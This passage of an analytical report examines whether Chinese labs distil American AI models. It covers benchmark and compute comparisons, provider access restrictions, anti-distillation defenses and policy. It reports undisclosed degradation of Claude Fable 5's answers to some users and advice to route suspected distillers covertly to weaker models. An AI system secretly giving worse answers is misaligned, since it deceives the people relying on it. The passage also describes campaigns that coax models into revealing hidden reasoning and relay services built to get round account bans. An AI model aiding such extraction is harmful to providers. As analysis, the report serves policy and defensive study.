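The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* points out that the gap widens over time in CAISI's figures but stays fairly steady on the Artificial Analysis index. It also suggests that CAISI may have a political agenda. NIST reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the center's first evaluation of DeepSeek, in 2025, as showing that "American AI dominates". For DeepSeek V4, at least, CAISI chose its tests before it had the results, so it could not have picked them because the model did badly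 on them.

The government tests of Moonshot's Kimi K3 covered only cybersecurity. In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, which measures how far a model gets in turning a known flaw in Chrome's JavaScript engine into a working attack. GLM-5.2 scored 24%, and The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gives an average of 76% for the leading American models. K3 did not reach the highest level, full control of the target, on any of the 41 tasks, while the American models reached it on an average of 20. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 got to step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. The testers had turned off some of the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability.

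GLM-5.3 did much better only weeks later. In an assessment of 17 September, CAISI called it the most cyber-capable open-weight model. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) quotes that assessment alongside Anthropic's own tests. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench, and Claude Mythos Preview in 56. Chance could easily explain a difference of six. About five months before publishing the comparison, Anthropic had kept Mythos Preview from the general public because of this ability.

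### Scores compared with training compute

Epoch AI's May table also gives estimated training compute for some models, so it allows a rough test of whether Chinese models score higher than expected for their compute.

| Model | Developer | Release | Training compute (FLOP) | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 126.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic | February 2025 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 142.0 |
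| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | DeepSeek | May 2025 | 4.0 × 10^24 | 142.2 |
| Grok 4 | xAI | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10^26 | 147.4 |
| Qwen3-235B | Alibaba | July 2025 | 4.8 × 10^24 | 145.8 |
| gpt-oss-120b | OpenAI | August 2025 | 4.9 × 10^24 | 140.8 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 | 150.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | DeepSeek | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10^24 | 146.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Moonshot | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10^24 | 148.2 |

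Uncertain compute estimates make it hard to tell how efficient the Chinese models are. Qwen3 scored only 4 points below GPT-5 with an estimated fourteenth of the compute, but Epoch AI labels the GPT-5 compute figure speculative. Its margin of error for such figures is wide enough that GPT-5 could have used less compute than Qwen3.

Grok 4 is a reason not to read too much into these ratios. Its estimated compute is about a hundred times Qwen3's, but it scored less than 2 points higher. Even the low end of Grok 4's estimated range is about three times Qwen3's compute. GPT-5 beat Grok 4 with a fraction of the estimated compute, although both come from American companies. Developers evidently differ a lot in how well they use their chips, whether or not they distill.

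The fairest comparison is between Qwen3 and gpt-oss-120b, which came out within two weeks of each other and used almost the same compute. Qwen3 scored 5 points higher. That could reflect help from a rival's model, but gpt-oss-120b has about half as many parameters, and OpenAI had a better model to sell. The uncertainty ranges also overlap, at 142 to 153 for Qwen3 and 135 to 148 for gpt-oss-120b.

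Algorithms improve so quickly that release dates matter as much as compute when comparing models. Between GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, American developers gained 16 points with only about 1.6 times the compute. DeepSeek gained 4 points between May and December 2025 with 5% more compute. Its V3.2 model scores 20 points higher than GPT-4 with a fifth of the compute, but most of that difference probably doesn't come from distillation.

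Epoch AI's table gives no compute figures for GLM-5, GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7, so even this rough test can't be run on many of the newest models.

### Other explanations for the same score

Suppose a Chinese model performs like an ordinary model trained on 12 times its estimated compute. Let u be the factor by which analysts underestimated its compute, a the advantage from better algorithms and data, and m the gain from distillation. Then

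u × a × m = 12

If the developer had twice as many chips as analysts thought and its methods were twice as efficient, distillation would account for the remaining factor of 3. If its methods alone accounted for the full factor of 12, distillation would have added nothing. The benchmark score reflects only the product of chips, efficiency and distillation, not the size of each. SCSP accepts this limit and warns that "Convergence does not establish causation."

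Undeclared chips are a serious possibility. CNAS lists smuggling and remote access to foreign hardware among the ways Chinese developers try to close the gap in computing power. Kratsios, who accused Moonshot of distilling Fable, has also alleged that it used Nvidia's GB300 chips, which US export controls cover, according to The Decoder. Both accusations could be true, but the more chips Moonshot had, the less of K3's performance has to be explained by distillation.

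Lambert argues in Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* (2026) that distillation is not the major factor, and he gives several other explanations. He thinks Z.ai uses compute far more efficiently than OpenAI or Anthropic, and he credits its skilled staff and close ties to Tsinghua University, where its founders worked. Z.ai's researchers have been building this line of models since 2021. Like any follower, the company can also learn from published research.

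Chinese developers also buy training material. Lambert reports that American data companies sell them reinforcement learning environments, which are simulated tasks used to train a model, though he is unsure how large this market is. Two developers who buy the same environments may produce models with similar strengths, even if neither trained on the outputs of the other's model.

Under some explanations, the real gain is smaller than the score suggests. Lambert says Z.ai probably cares slightly more about public benchmarks than OpenAI or Anthropic do, because its scores directly affect its share price. He adds that many companies buy training data for the benchmarks where they are behind. Z.ai can also concentrate on fewer uses, because its flagship models work only with text and it doesn't have to balance image skills against coding.

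### Patterns that distillation would leave

A distilled model should improve most in the skills its developer asked the teacher model about. GLM-5.3 seems to fit this prediction. Anthropic alleges that Zhipu, the company behind Z.ai, used American models to solve and grade cybersecurity exercises in June and July 2026. GLM-5.3 came out in August with much stronger cyber skills. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that Z.ai measured its score on ExploitBench at 54.4%, more than twice the score the government testers had measured for GLM-5.2. Both versions use the same pre-trained model, so the improvement must have come from post-training.

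Z.ai attributes the gain to reinforcement learning with "more environments, more diverse tasks, and more compute". Lambert, who wrote before Anthropic published its allegation, accepts this and argues that nobody can simply distill environments or the systems to run them. But Z.ai's description is also compatible with the allegation, because a teacher model can solve exercises or grade answers for use in post-training. Even without a teacher, developers have good reasons to concentrate on coding, because customers pay for it and a program can check the answers.

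DeepSeek fits the prediction less well. In CAISI's tests, V4 came closest to the American models in mathematics, which is not on the US agencies' detailed list of the skills DeepSeek targeted. But the list covers an earlier period, and the mathematics tests are now too easy to show much difference. V4 and GPT-5.5 both scored at least 96% on all three.

The Decoder argues that Kimi K3's weak cyber results further support the case for distillation. Anthropic's safeguards block advanced requests for help with cyberattacks, so training data collected from Claude would contain few good answers on the subject. K3 could then match American models on general tests but not on exploits. This is plausible, but a developer that had done little cyber training would get the same result. Weak cyber results would also not be a sign of distillation if Anthropic is right that its student models gained dangerous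 cyber abilities from exchanges that contained little about cybersecurity.

Distillation should also help less on tests unlike the material the teacher provided. Chinese models tend to score worse on private tests. In CAISI's evaluation, GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.8 both scored 91% on the public science test GPQA Diamond, but on the private PortBench, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and Opus 4.8 scored 61%. Z.ai had described GLM-5.2's coding ability as between that of Opus 4.7 and 4.8. *How far behind are open models* finds that public benchmarks understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two.

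Training aimed at public benchmarks would produce the same weakness, and poor hosting could too. Evaluators often run open Chinese models through outside providers to keep their questions private, and *How far behind are open models* notes that a badly configured service may lower the scores. Poor hosting doesn't explain CAISI's results, because CAISI ran the models on its own cloud servers and reproduced some of the developers' published scores. Prompting also matters, as GLM-5.2's mathematics scores were 5 to 10% lower without a prompt that Z.ai recommends.

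The pattern isn't specific to Chinese models. In CAISI's table of V4 results, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini has nearly the same profile as DeepSeek V4. It scored 73% on the public programming test and 41% on the private one. OpenAI may well have distilled its mini model from a larger one. If so, the profile could be typical of distilled models, but it would not show whether a company distilled its own model or a rival's. The profile could also be typical of any model that cost less to train.

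The timing of improvements is harder to interpret. DeepSeek released R1 four months after OpenAI's o1-preview, the first widely available reasoning model. By contrast, *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* finds that it took more than a year for an open model, Meta's Llama 3 405B, to match GPT-4. We would expect DeepSeek's faster response if it had access to o1-preview's answers. But DeepSeek may already have been working on reasoning, or may have needed only to learn that such models worked. R1-Zero is evidence that DeepSeek's own method could produce most of the gain in mathematics.

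Moonshot's recent models offer a slightly better test, because it released them at intervals of about twelve weeks.

| Model | Release | ECI | Gain over the previous model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | 145.6 | |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 148.2 | 2.6 |
| Kimi K2.6 | April 2026 | 151.6 | 3.4 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 158 | About 6 |

The largest gain followed Fable 5, which came out in June. That is consistent with the US agencies' claim that Moonshot trained K3 on Fable's answers. But K3 was also a new and very large model, and Lambert thinks Moonshot is particularly good at pre-training. The uncertainty range for a single score can span more than 10 points, so the acceleration may not be real.

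### Can a distiller overtake its teacher?

The lag of Chinese models behind US models is consistent with distillation, but also with almost any other account of how a company with fewer chips builds its models. It is more useful to ask whether a company that relies on a rival's answers can ever get ahead of that rival.

The case against starts with the delay. A developer can collect answers only after it gets access to the teacher, and then it has to train and release its own model while the rival keeps improving. Suppose distillation brings the student within s points of the teacher, the student comes out L months later, and the frontier rises by g points a month. To lead on release, the student must gain more than

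s + g × L

points from other sources. From GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, OpenAI gained about 8 points in eight and a half months, or roughly one a month. With s at 5 and a delay of four months, the student's developer would have to add more than 9 points through its own work. Moonshot's whole gain from K2.6 to K3 was about 6. The student's developer also has to supply any new idea that its teacher lacks.

However, a student model can surpass its teacher through its own reinforcement learning, by learning from several teachers with different strengths, or because its developer focuses on fewer skills.

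GLM-5.3 may already be an example on some tests. In Anthropic's test of exploiting compiled programs, it took full control of the target program's execution in 4% of 100 tasks, while Claude Opus 4.6 failed at all of them, Kumari reports. Zhipu allegedly used Opus 4.6 to grade its cyber exercises. On CyberGym, a test of finding software flaws, Z.ai reported 84.5% for GLM-5.3, 83.8% for Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 83.6% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A lead of less than one point in a company's own results is weak evidence, and GLM-5.3 scored only 54.4% on ExploitBench, far behind Mythos 5's 78.0%. It ranked second to Claude Fable 5 on FrontierSWE, an independent test of difficult programming projects, according to KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate*.

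These results suggest that a developer that trails overall can surpass the leaders in particular skills, whether or not it distills their models. No Chinese model is ahead of the best American one on any of the broad measures above.

Comparisons of released models also favor the company that releases faster. Lambert estimates that Z.ai publishes a model within days of finishing it, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic take months. Suppose an American company finishes a model in January and releases it in April, and a Chinese company finishes and releases an equally good one in May. The Chinese company appears to be one month behind but is actually four months behind. A Chinese company could even have the best model on the market for a while without being ahead of the models American companies use internally.

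It also couldn't have distilled those internal models unless someone gave it access. Lambert nevertheless thinks fast releases could become a lasting advantage. If developers come to depend on user data to improve their next models, a company that releases earlier will start collecting that data sooner.

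## What happened when developers restricted access

Benchmark scores can't show whether a model's capability came from distillation, better methods or undeclared chips. Cutting off access comes closer to an experiment, because developers who depend on American models' answers should progress more slowly without them. American companies have tightened access several times since 2024, but most of the restrictions left determined users with another route. They therefore provide more evidence about how access works than about how much the answers improve a developer's models.

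### OpenAI's block on China in 2024

OpenAI never officially offered its API in China, but *OpenAI Blocks China and Elsewhere* reports that the company enforced this limit lightly and appears to have served developers there anyway. In June 2024, OpenAI warned those developers that it would cut off their access on 9 July. *OpenAI Taking Steps to Block China’s Access to Its AI Tools* (2024), a Bloomberg story carried by ITPro Today, found no clear reason for the timing.

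The warning led Chinese AI companies to compete for OpenAI's customers. Alibaba and Zhipu posted notices inviting developers to switch to their models, and Baidu also tried to win them over. A domestic model was a reasonable substitute for an ordinary developer, and the Chinese companies gained users.

OpenAI's block on direct access from China did not keep new American models' answers out of the country. OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024, two months after the block took effect, and by November researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University had built a training set partly from o1's answers. They may have used a public dataset or a colleague's account abroad. The US agencies say DeepSeek's campaigns began in late 2024, also after the block.

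Location checks also flagged people by mistake. The Decoder's *OpenAI to restrict API access for unsupported countries in July* describes a developer who received a warning and tried to comply, but could not tell which of several projects had caused it. After the developer asked repeatedly, OpenAI's support team said the requests came from China or Hong Kong. The apparent source was a web service that carried about 5% of the developer's traffic.

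### Identity checks for advanced models

In April 2025 OpenAI began asking API customers to prove their identity before using some of its advanced models. IT Brew's *OpenAI's API verification for orgs a first step, say analysts* (2025) reports that the check required a government ID from a supported country and each ID could verify one organization every 90 days. OpenAI said it wanted to reduce unsafe use by a small minority of developers. Gartner analyst Avivah Litan called the check a "baby step" and warned of a false sense of security.

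The rules were stricter by October 2026. According to OpenAI's *API Organization Verification*, a person can verify only one account or organization, and OpenAI may ask for a selfie or check a company's tax and registration records. An applicant who fails keeps their existing access but can't use the additional models and features that require verification.

Under the 2025 rule, one ID could verify about four organizations a year. A network that wanted 25,000 verified organizations, roughly the number of accounts Anthropic linked to Alibaba in June 2026, would have needed about 6,000 IDs over a year. It would now need 25,000 IDs. But a distiller may not need that many, because one verified business can send many requests. An ID check also cannot establish whether the person who passed it is forwarding requests for someone else.

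The US agencies allege that Z.AI had taken billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 by mid-2026, more than a year after the checks began. If the allegation is true, the checks did not keep Z.AI out. The checks may still have reduced the total amount taken, but OpenAI has not published figures from before and after they began. Help Net Security reports that the agencies recommend stronger identity checks and monitoring for single subscriptions with as much usage as a whole company.

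### Anthropic's ownership rule

Anthropic already refused customers in China, and on 4 September 2025 it tightened its restrictions. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) bars any organization more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies from unsupported regions, wherever it operates. A Singapore company wholly owned by a Hangzhou company could previously present itself as a Singaporean customer, but the new rule bars it because of its owner.

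Chinese law can compel companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, and Anthropic argues that companies find this hard to resist wherever they operate and whatever their staff want. It reasons that a subsidiary of such a company could therefore pass on what it builds with Claude for military use. Anthropic also named distillation as a risk.

An Anthropic executive told the Financial Times that the company's ban on China-controlled firms would cost it "the low hundreds of millions of dollars" in revenue, according to Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025). Nicholas Cook, a lawyer who had worked in China for 15 years, expected the commercial effect to be modest because many Chinese groups had already chosen local models. He told AFP that the ban was the first formal, public one of its kind by a major US AI company, according to TRT World's *US tech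 giant Anthropic bans China-controlled firms amid AI security concerns*.

At least one well-known product, ByteDance's Singapore-based coding application Trae, complied by removing Claude, according to Chang and Hsiao in *Anthropic bans Chinese-controlled entities from accessing Claude models*. KrASIA's *ByteDance app drops Anthropic’s Claude models* (2025) adds that Trae planned to maintain its performance with models from DeepSeek and from two American companies, OpenAI and Google.

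Compliance was poor inside the large companies. In July 2026 the Financial Times found that Ant, the payments group, gave employees Claude accounts through its Singapore entity, and that ByteDance reimbursed engineers for personal subscriptions. Other companies reached Claude through foreign subsidiaries and Microsoft's cloud. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Reportedly Moves Tightens Rules After Chinese Firms Bypass Claude Ban* notes that this breached Anthropic's terms but reportedly broke neither US nor Chinese law. These cases involve staff using Claude at work, and the report does not link them to distillation, but they show that the ownership rule was still easy to bypass ten months after it took effect.

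Anthropic responded with closer monitoring, including checks on the time zones of users' computers. Alibaba told its employees to stop using Claude Code after reports that it contained hidden code that could flag users in China or with links to Chinese labs, according to The Decoder's *Claude Code's complicated China problem involves bans on both sides*. An Anthropic employee described the code as a March experiment to combat account abuse.

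OpenAI and Google chose different rules, which Atlantic Council's *Country-based AI controls are failing. The spyware industry demonstrates why* compares.

| Provider | Rule for a Chinese-owned company outside mainland China |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | Barred if companies from unsupported regions own more than half |
| OpenAI | Some allowed in places where OpenAI can enforce safeguards, but not in Hong Kong |
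| Google | Allowed in Singapore and Hong Kong under terms that ban distillation |

OpenAI and Google confirmed that they had sold AI access to Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. The Pentagon lists all three parent companies as having links to China's military, but the sales were legal. OpenAI defended its policy by saying that nationality alone should not decide access, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Google sold AI access to blacklisted China firms*.

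OpenAI's approach has a practical advantage, because a subsidiary that buys access openly leaves a name and a payment record. In June 2026, OpenAI suspended API users affiliated with Alibaba over suspected distillation. Anthropic, by contrast, had barred Alibaba and then found thousands of accounts under other names. But OpenAI could act only after it suspected distillation, and it has not disclosed how much Alibaba had collected by then.

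Anthropic has reported far more distillation since the rule than before it. But it published its first counts in February 2026 and may have become better at detection, so the increase doesn't show that the rule backfired. If Anthropic's figures are right, several Chinese developers still had access to Claude after September 2025, so the progress of Chinese models since then doesn't show that they could do without it.

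### Transfer stations

A transfer station forwards its customers' requests under its own accounts, so the provider deals only with the station. This makes the usual checks much less informative.

| What the provider checks | Customer in China, direct | Same customer through a transfer station |
|---|---|---|
| Location | China | The place the station's traffic appears to come from |
| Ownership | The Chinese parent company | The station's owner, or the person whose identity it uses |
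| Pattern of use | One company's requests | Many customers' requests, mixed together |

A stricter ownership rule therefore has little effect on a distiller that already uses a station. The rule can even bring the station new customers, because a subsidiary that used to buy directly must now find another route. The NSA, CISA and FBI describe software that automatically switches routes when a provider blocks one. According to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Says Chinese AI Firms Used 16 Million Claude Queries* (2026), Anthropic found that a new account soon replaces a banned one and that the networks have no single point of failure.

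iFeng's *Anthropic拟全面封禁地下通道* (2026), a Chinese retelling of the Financial Times report, says the largest companies seldom use transfer stations because they fear leaking source code and business plans. This is probably less of a concern for distillation, because mathematics problems reveal much less than private code, although they may show a competitor what a lab is working on.

The trade in saved conversations makes distillation hard to stop entirely, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026). The original user may be a legitimate customer, and by the time a lab buys the transcript, the provider has no suspicious account left to close.

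### Hiding the reasoning

Providers can also serve every customer but withhold the model's full reasoning trace, showing only a short summary or nothing before the answer. A customer may read in the summary that the model tried factoring an equation and then switched to a substitution, but not see the algebra and failed attempts that a student model could learn from.

OpenAI hid its models' reasoning traces by default. Google at first showed Gemini's but soon stopped, and Lambert wrote in Interconnects that the likely reason was fear of distillation. Muennighoff and colleagues had used Gemini's visible traces to build s1, and anyone repeating their work after the change would have needed a different teacher model. Customers also lose the ability to read exactly why a model took an action, such as deleting the wrong file.

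Jiang's experiment suggests that hiding the reasoning protects mathematical ability better than short coding skills.

Distilling labs responded by trying to make models reveal their hidden reasoning. This was the aim of the 100,000-prompt campaign that Google reported, and of much of the traffic that Anthropic attributes to Alibaba. Providers can't just delete the reasoning trace after each answer, because a model needs its earlier reasoning to continue a long task. The customer's software may therefore send the trace back to the provider, in protected form, with the next request. A distiller may be able to recover the text if another account or an older model can read the protected trace.

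### Anthropic's measures of October 2026

On 12 October 2026 Anthropic reported that it had closed several of these openings for distillation. It said distillers were extracting 90 to 99% fewer reasoning tokens than before, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*. KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques* gives the fullest description of the measures.

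| Measure | Scope | Cost to honest customers |
|---|---|---|
| No editing of certain earlier parts of a conversation | Claude Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5, for API accounts created since 31 August | Some developers had to change their software |
| Limits on which models and accounts can read a trace | Older models can't read newer models' traces; with Sonnet 5.5, only the organization that made the request can use the trace | Less freedom to move work between models and accounts |
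| Two classifiers that look for attempts to extract reasoning | Sonnet 5.5, Opus 5 and 5.5, Fable 5 and 5.1 | Anthropic puts wrongful blocks below 0.1% |
| Bans on linked accounts | Tens of thousands, some within two hours of a campaign's start | Possible wrongful bans |
| Charges for some blocked requests | Since 24 September | Customers pay for some wrongful blocks |

Providers can make distillation more expensive, without stopping it completely, by banning accounts quickly. As an invented example, suppose an account costs $20 a month and can handle 1,000 exchanges a day. If it survives for 30 days, each exchange costs less than a tenth of a cent. If Anthropic closes it after two hours, it has handled about 83 exchanges at 24 cents each, or 360 times as much. The charges for blocked requests also raise the distiller's costs, since a distiller usually has to try many wordings before one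 succeeds.

Anthropic says it gave up trillions of tokens of paid traffic. Anthropic also compares the system's robustness to that of its safeguards against helping with biological weapons.

Even with a false-positive rate below 0.1%, many of the requests that the classifiers block could be legitimate if distillation is rare. If 1% of one million requests come from distillers and the classifiers catch 95% of those, they block 9,500 distillation requests and up to 990 legitimate ones, so up to about 9% of blocked requests are legitimate. If only 0.1% come from distillers, the classifiers block 950 distillation requests and up to 999 legitimate ones, and the legitimate share rises to as much as 51%.

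The rate also adds up over a long task. If it applied separately to each request, a programming session with 200 requests would have a chance of

1 − 0.999^200 ≈ 18%

of at least one wrongful block. The true figure is probably lower, because 0.1% is a ceiling and mistakes tend to cluster in unusual kinds of work. Someone who studies how models reason would then suffer much more than the average customer. Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs* reports that Anthropic acknowledges some legitimate requests will fail.

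### What a 90% fall can show

Anthropic measured the fall in extraction on its own platform, and no outsider has audited the measurement. Anthropic can count only the extraction it detects, so if some distillers learned to avoid its detectors, the tokens they continued to collect would be missing from the count.

Distillers may also have moved to other providers. Suppose a lab needs 100 billion reasoning tokens and gets 60 billion from Claude and 40 billion from other American models. After the new measures, it gets 6 billion from Claude and 94 billion from the others. Anthropic would correctly report a 90% fall, but the lab's training set would be as large as before. To rule this out, someone would have to combine several providers' records for the same weeks, and no provider has published such a comparison.

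Anthropic seems to expect some distillers to move to less protected services. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that the company urged other model providers and cloud platforms to adopt similar defenses to prevent this. Moving might still set a lab back, because another model's answers may be worse for the skill the lab wants or take new experiments to use well.

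Another possibility is that distillers now collect different material from Claude. The reported figure covers reasoning tokens, so it would not include finished code or the commands Claude issues during a long task. The small-student experiments suggest that models can learn programming quite well from such material. The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* quotes Anthropic's view that reasoning transcripts are the most valuable kind of data. Losing them would hurt distillers, but the remaining material is still valuable.

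The remaining tokens may also be enough for some purposes. If a campaign extracted 100 billion reasoning tokens before developers restricted access, a 90% fall would leave 10 billion, more than the 6.4 billion Epoch AI estimates for R1's fine-tuning set. A 99% fall would leave 1 billion, a serious loss for a lab that wanted broad coverage, but s1 improved a great deal from only 1,000 examples.

The result is also very recent, as Anthropic's report came only six weeks after the first of the new measures began. The company says they have not yet faced an extremely sophisticated and persistent attack, and it does not know how long they will keep working. Still, they are the best candidate so far for a restriction that removes something Chinese labs want. If the fall is real and lasts, and other providers adopt similar measures, the models those labs train in 2027 would give a much better test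 of how much the labs depended on Claude.

### Making answers poor training data

Researchers have also tried to let the distiller collect as many answers as it likes but make them bad teaching material. *Antidistillation Sampling* (Savani and colleagues, 2025) does this by changing how the teacher chooses each token. The provider uses a smaller model as a stand-in for the unknown student. For each possible next token v, its software estimates how much the stand-in's error L on a set of tasks would rise if the stand-in trained on that token. If s(v) is the probability that the stand-in gives to v, a small training step moves its parameters in the direction ∇ log s(v), so the change in error is roughly proportional to

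Δ(v) = ∇L · ∇ log s(v)

The teacher then picks tokens with probability

q(v) ∝ p(v)^(1/τ) × exp(λ Δ(v))

where p(v) is its usual probability, τ is the sampling temperature and λ controls how strongly the provider favors harmful training tokens. The table gives an invented example with τ and λ both set to 1.

| Next token | Teacher's usual probability | Δ | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A clear next step | 60% | −0.5 | 36% |
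| A valid but less instructive step | 39.9% | +0.5 | 64% |
| A wrong number | 0.1% | +1 | 0.3% |

The teacher now prefers a step that teaches the student less, and it still almost never writes the wrong number. But raising λ increases both the protection and the damage. A small value hardly affects the student, while a large one makes the teacher choose tokens it would normally rarely choose, which noticeably lowers its accuracy. Paying customers get the same altered text unless the provider can tell them from distillers. The method also depends on the stand-in, because a token that harms a small stand-in may not harm a much larger student from another company.

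The bound in *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* suggests a defense that need not make any single answer worse. The bound shrinks as the number of independent examples grows, so a provider could weaken distillation by returning closely matching answers to matching questions. Suppose a distiller asks 100,000 questions 16 times each, from different accounts, to collect a variety of solutions. If all 16 answers to each question are the same, the distiller gets only 100,000 independent examples after paying for 1.6 million. The bound is then √16, or four, times larger than if all 1.6 million were independent. A customer who asks once would notice no difference, but one who asks again for a better answer might not get one.

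Cruder changes have done little in experiments. Jiang grouped defenses into those that modify an answer, corrupt it or withhold part of it, and found that withholding the model's reasoning steps was the most effective. Deliberate errors hardly hurt the student model but would make the service useless to honest customers.

Even these tests may flatter the defenses. Libon and colleagues (2026) took up the question of what it means to break one, and a common weakness of the published tests is that the simulated distiller does not adapt. It trains on whatever it receives. A real one can run the code, repeat a question or have another model check the result. If a provider corrupts 30% of its answers, and a check rejects 95% of the bad ones and 5% of the good ones, the share of bad answers in the remaining set falls to

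(0.30 × 0.05) / (0.30 × 0.05 + 0.70 × 0.95) ≈ 2%

The distiller then has to collect about 1.5 times as many answers to get the same number of good ones, which it can probably do. Zhipu allegedly used Claude to clean traces it had already collected, and the US agencies describe systems that check answer quality for signs of countermeasures. A test against a distiller that does no checking is therefore weak evidence about these companies.

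The agencies nevertheless suggest that when providers suspect distillation, they vary their responses, limit the depth of reasoning or introduce stylistic inconsistencies. They also advise sending suspected operators to a weaker model without telling them. The secrecy makes it harder for a distiller to notice the change and switch accounts, but it also makes it harder for an innocent customer to notice that they are getting a weaker model.

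When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it lowered the quality of the model's answers to some requests for help with training frontier models without telling users. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that users objected so strongly that Anthropic switched to a visible downgrade within days. Lambert had written that a model that secretly becomes less intelligent is "categorically misaligned".

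According to Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, requests that Fable 5's classifiers flag as distillation are also rerouted to Claude Opus 4.8, and the user is told. This limits the harm from mistakes, because a wrongly flagged customer still gets an answer from a capable model. However, a distiller gets one too, and the US agencies list Opus 4.8 among the models Z.AI learned from.

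### Sanctions and bills

The US government has mostly left enforcement to the companies. Its formal threats have had little visible result so far.

| Action | Status in mid-October 2026 |
|---|---|
| Information sharing | The White House promised it in April; the agencies published warning signs and advice in September |
| Sanctions and Entity List designations | Bessent threatened them in July; the government had listed no company over distillation |
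| China FIREWALL Act (H.R. 10670) | Two members of the House introduced it on 1 October |
| Section 1651 of the Senate's defense bill | Proposed, not law |
| Export directive on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Imposed in June, lifted by 1 July |

The Entity List names foreign organizations that US suppliers need a license to serve. WHDH's *US claims Chinese AI firms are carrying out ‘industrial-scale’ theft*, a CNN report, quotes Bessent's condition that the distillation must "cross the line into IP theft". That may be hard to prove. Hindustan Times' *Is China Stealing American AI?*, a Wall Street Journal explainer, reports that some legal specialists doubt a model's output is intellectual property in the way a book is, and say a distiller learns from the text without directly copying it. The government would have a stronger case against the use of fraudulent accounts than against the training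 itself.

American companies could sue for breach of their terms, but they would need conclusive evidence against a lab that may have acted through foreign middlemen, and the models could be obsolete before the case ended. The industry also disagrees about what the government should do. In July, Nvidia, Microsoft and other companies warned in an open letter against "sweeping restrictions" on useful techniques and asked for targeted legal and commercial remedies. Zhou reports that David Sacks, a prominent adviser to Donald Trump on AI, suggested that companies' own defenses could reduce the need for immediate government action. If officials accept this, Anthropic's unaudited figures could influence policy.

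Neither bill in the table would stop anyone from collecting a model's answers. The bill from Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Nick LaLota would bar federal agencies from using Chinese AI models or buying software built on them, with exceptions for law enforcement, national security and security research. Section 1651 would apply to the Defense Department and cover ten named developers, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba. Both would reduce the rewards of distillation only slightly, since the companies could still sell to other customers.

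Section 1651 also covers models that derive substantially from restricted ones, including through distillation. An American company that trains on a Chinese model's answers could therefore lose its defense customers. Thinking Machines, for example, might have to show that Kimi K2.5's contribution to its Inkling model was not substantial.

### Export controls on the models themselves

The US government has tried once to control access to a model directly. On 12 June 2026 Anthropic disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all customers because a directive required it to suspend access by foreign nationals, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026). The law firm advised other developers to consider whether they needed ways to check their users' nationality. Anthropic objected that applying the same rule across the industry would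 "essentially halt all new model deployments", DW reports.

Anthropic restored access on 1 July, after the government lifted the restrictions. The Atlantic Council sees this as a return to a system where each company decides whom to serve. The Council points out that US export law still allows a listed Chinese parent to use American models through an unrestricted subsidiary in Singapore.

The shutdown is also relevant to the disputed claim that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on a significant amount of Fable 5 data. If the shutdown applied to everyone, customers could use Fable 5 on only about 18 days (three in June and fifteen in July) of the 37 between its system card and the K3 preview. To match the size of R1's fine-tuning set in the three June days, Moonshot would have had to collect about 267,000 answers a day, starting almost as soon as the model appeared. If it began in July, it had about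 two weeks to collect the answers, train on them and test the result.

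## How laws and verification proposals count distilled models

Access restrictions aim to stop developers from collecting a rival's answers, but lawmakers also have to decide how to treat a model that has already learned from those answers. Several laws and draft treaties use training compute to decide which models to regulate, and a distilled model can be more capable than its compute suggests. The EU counts a small part of the teacher's computation toward the distilled model's total. New York passed a law in 2025 that named distilled models, then dropped the clause nine months later.

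We can compare the rules by applying them to one hypothetical student. Its developer used 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train it, including the training on a teacher's answers. That total is about Epoch AI's estimate for DeepSeek-R1. The developer bought the answers through resellers, and they came to 7.6 × 10^11 tokens, as in the earlier example based on Anthropic's count for Alibaba. The teacher is an American model with 200 billion active parameters that took 2 × 10^26 FLOP and more than $100 million to train. The student is smaller but has similar abilities, and its developer offers it in the EU, New York and California.

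### The EU counts the answers but not the teacher

The EU's AI Act has two tiers of duties for general-purpose models. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model that generates text normally belongs in the lower tier if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP. The student's training used forty times that amount, so its developer must adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. The developer must also write technical documentation, unless the model qualifies for the open-source exemption.

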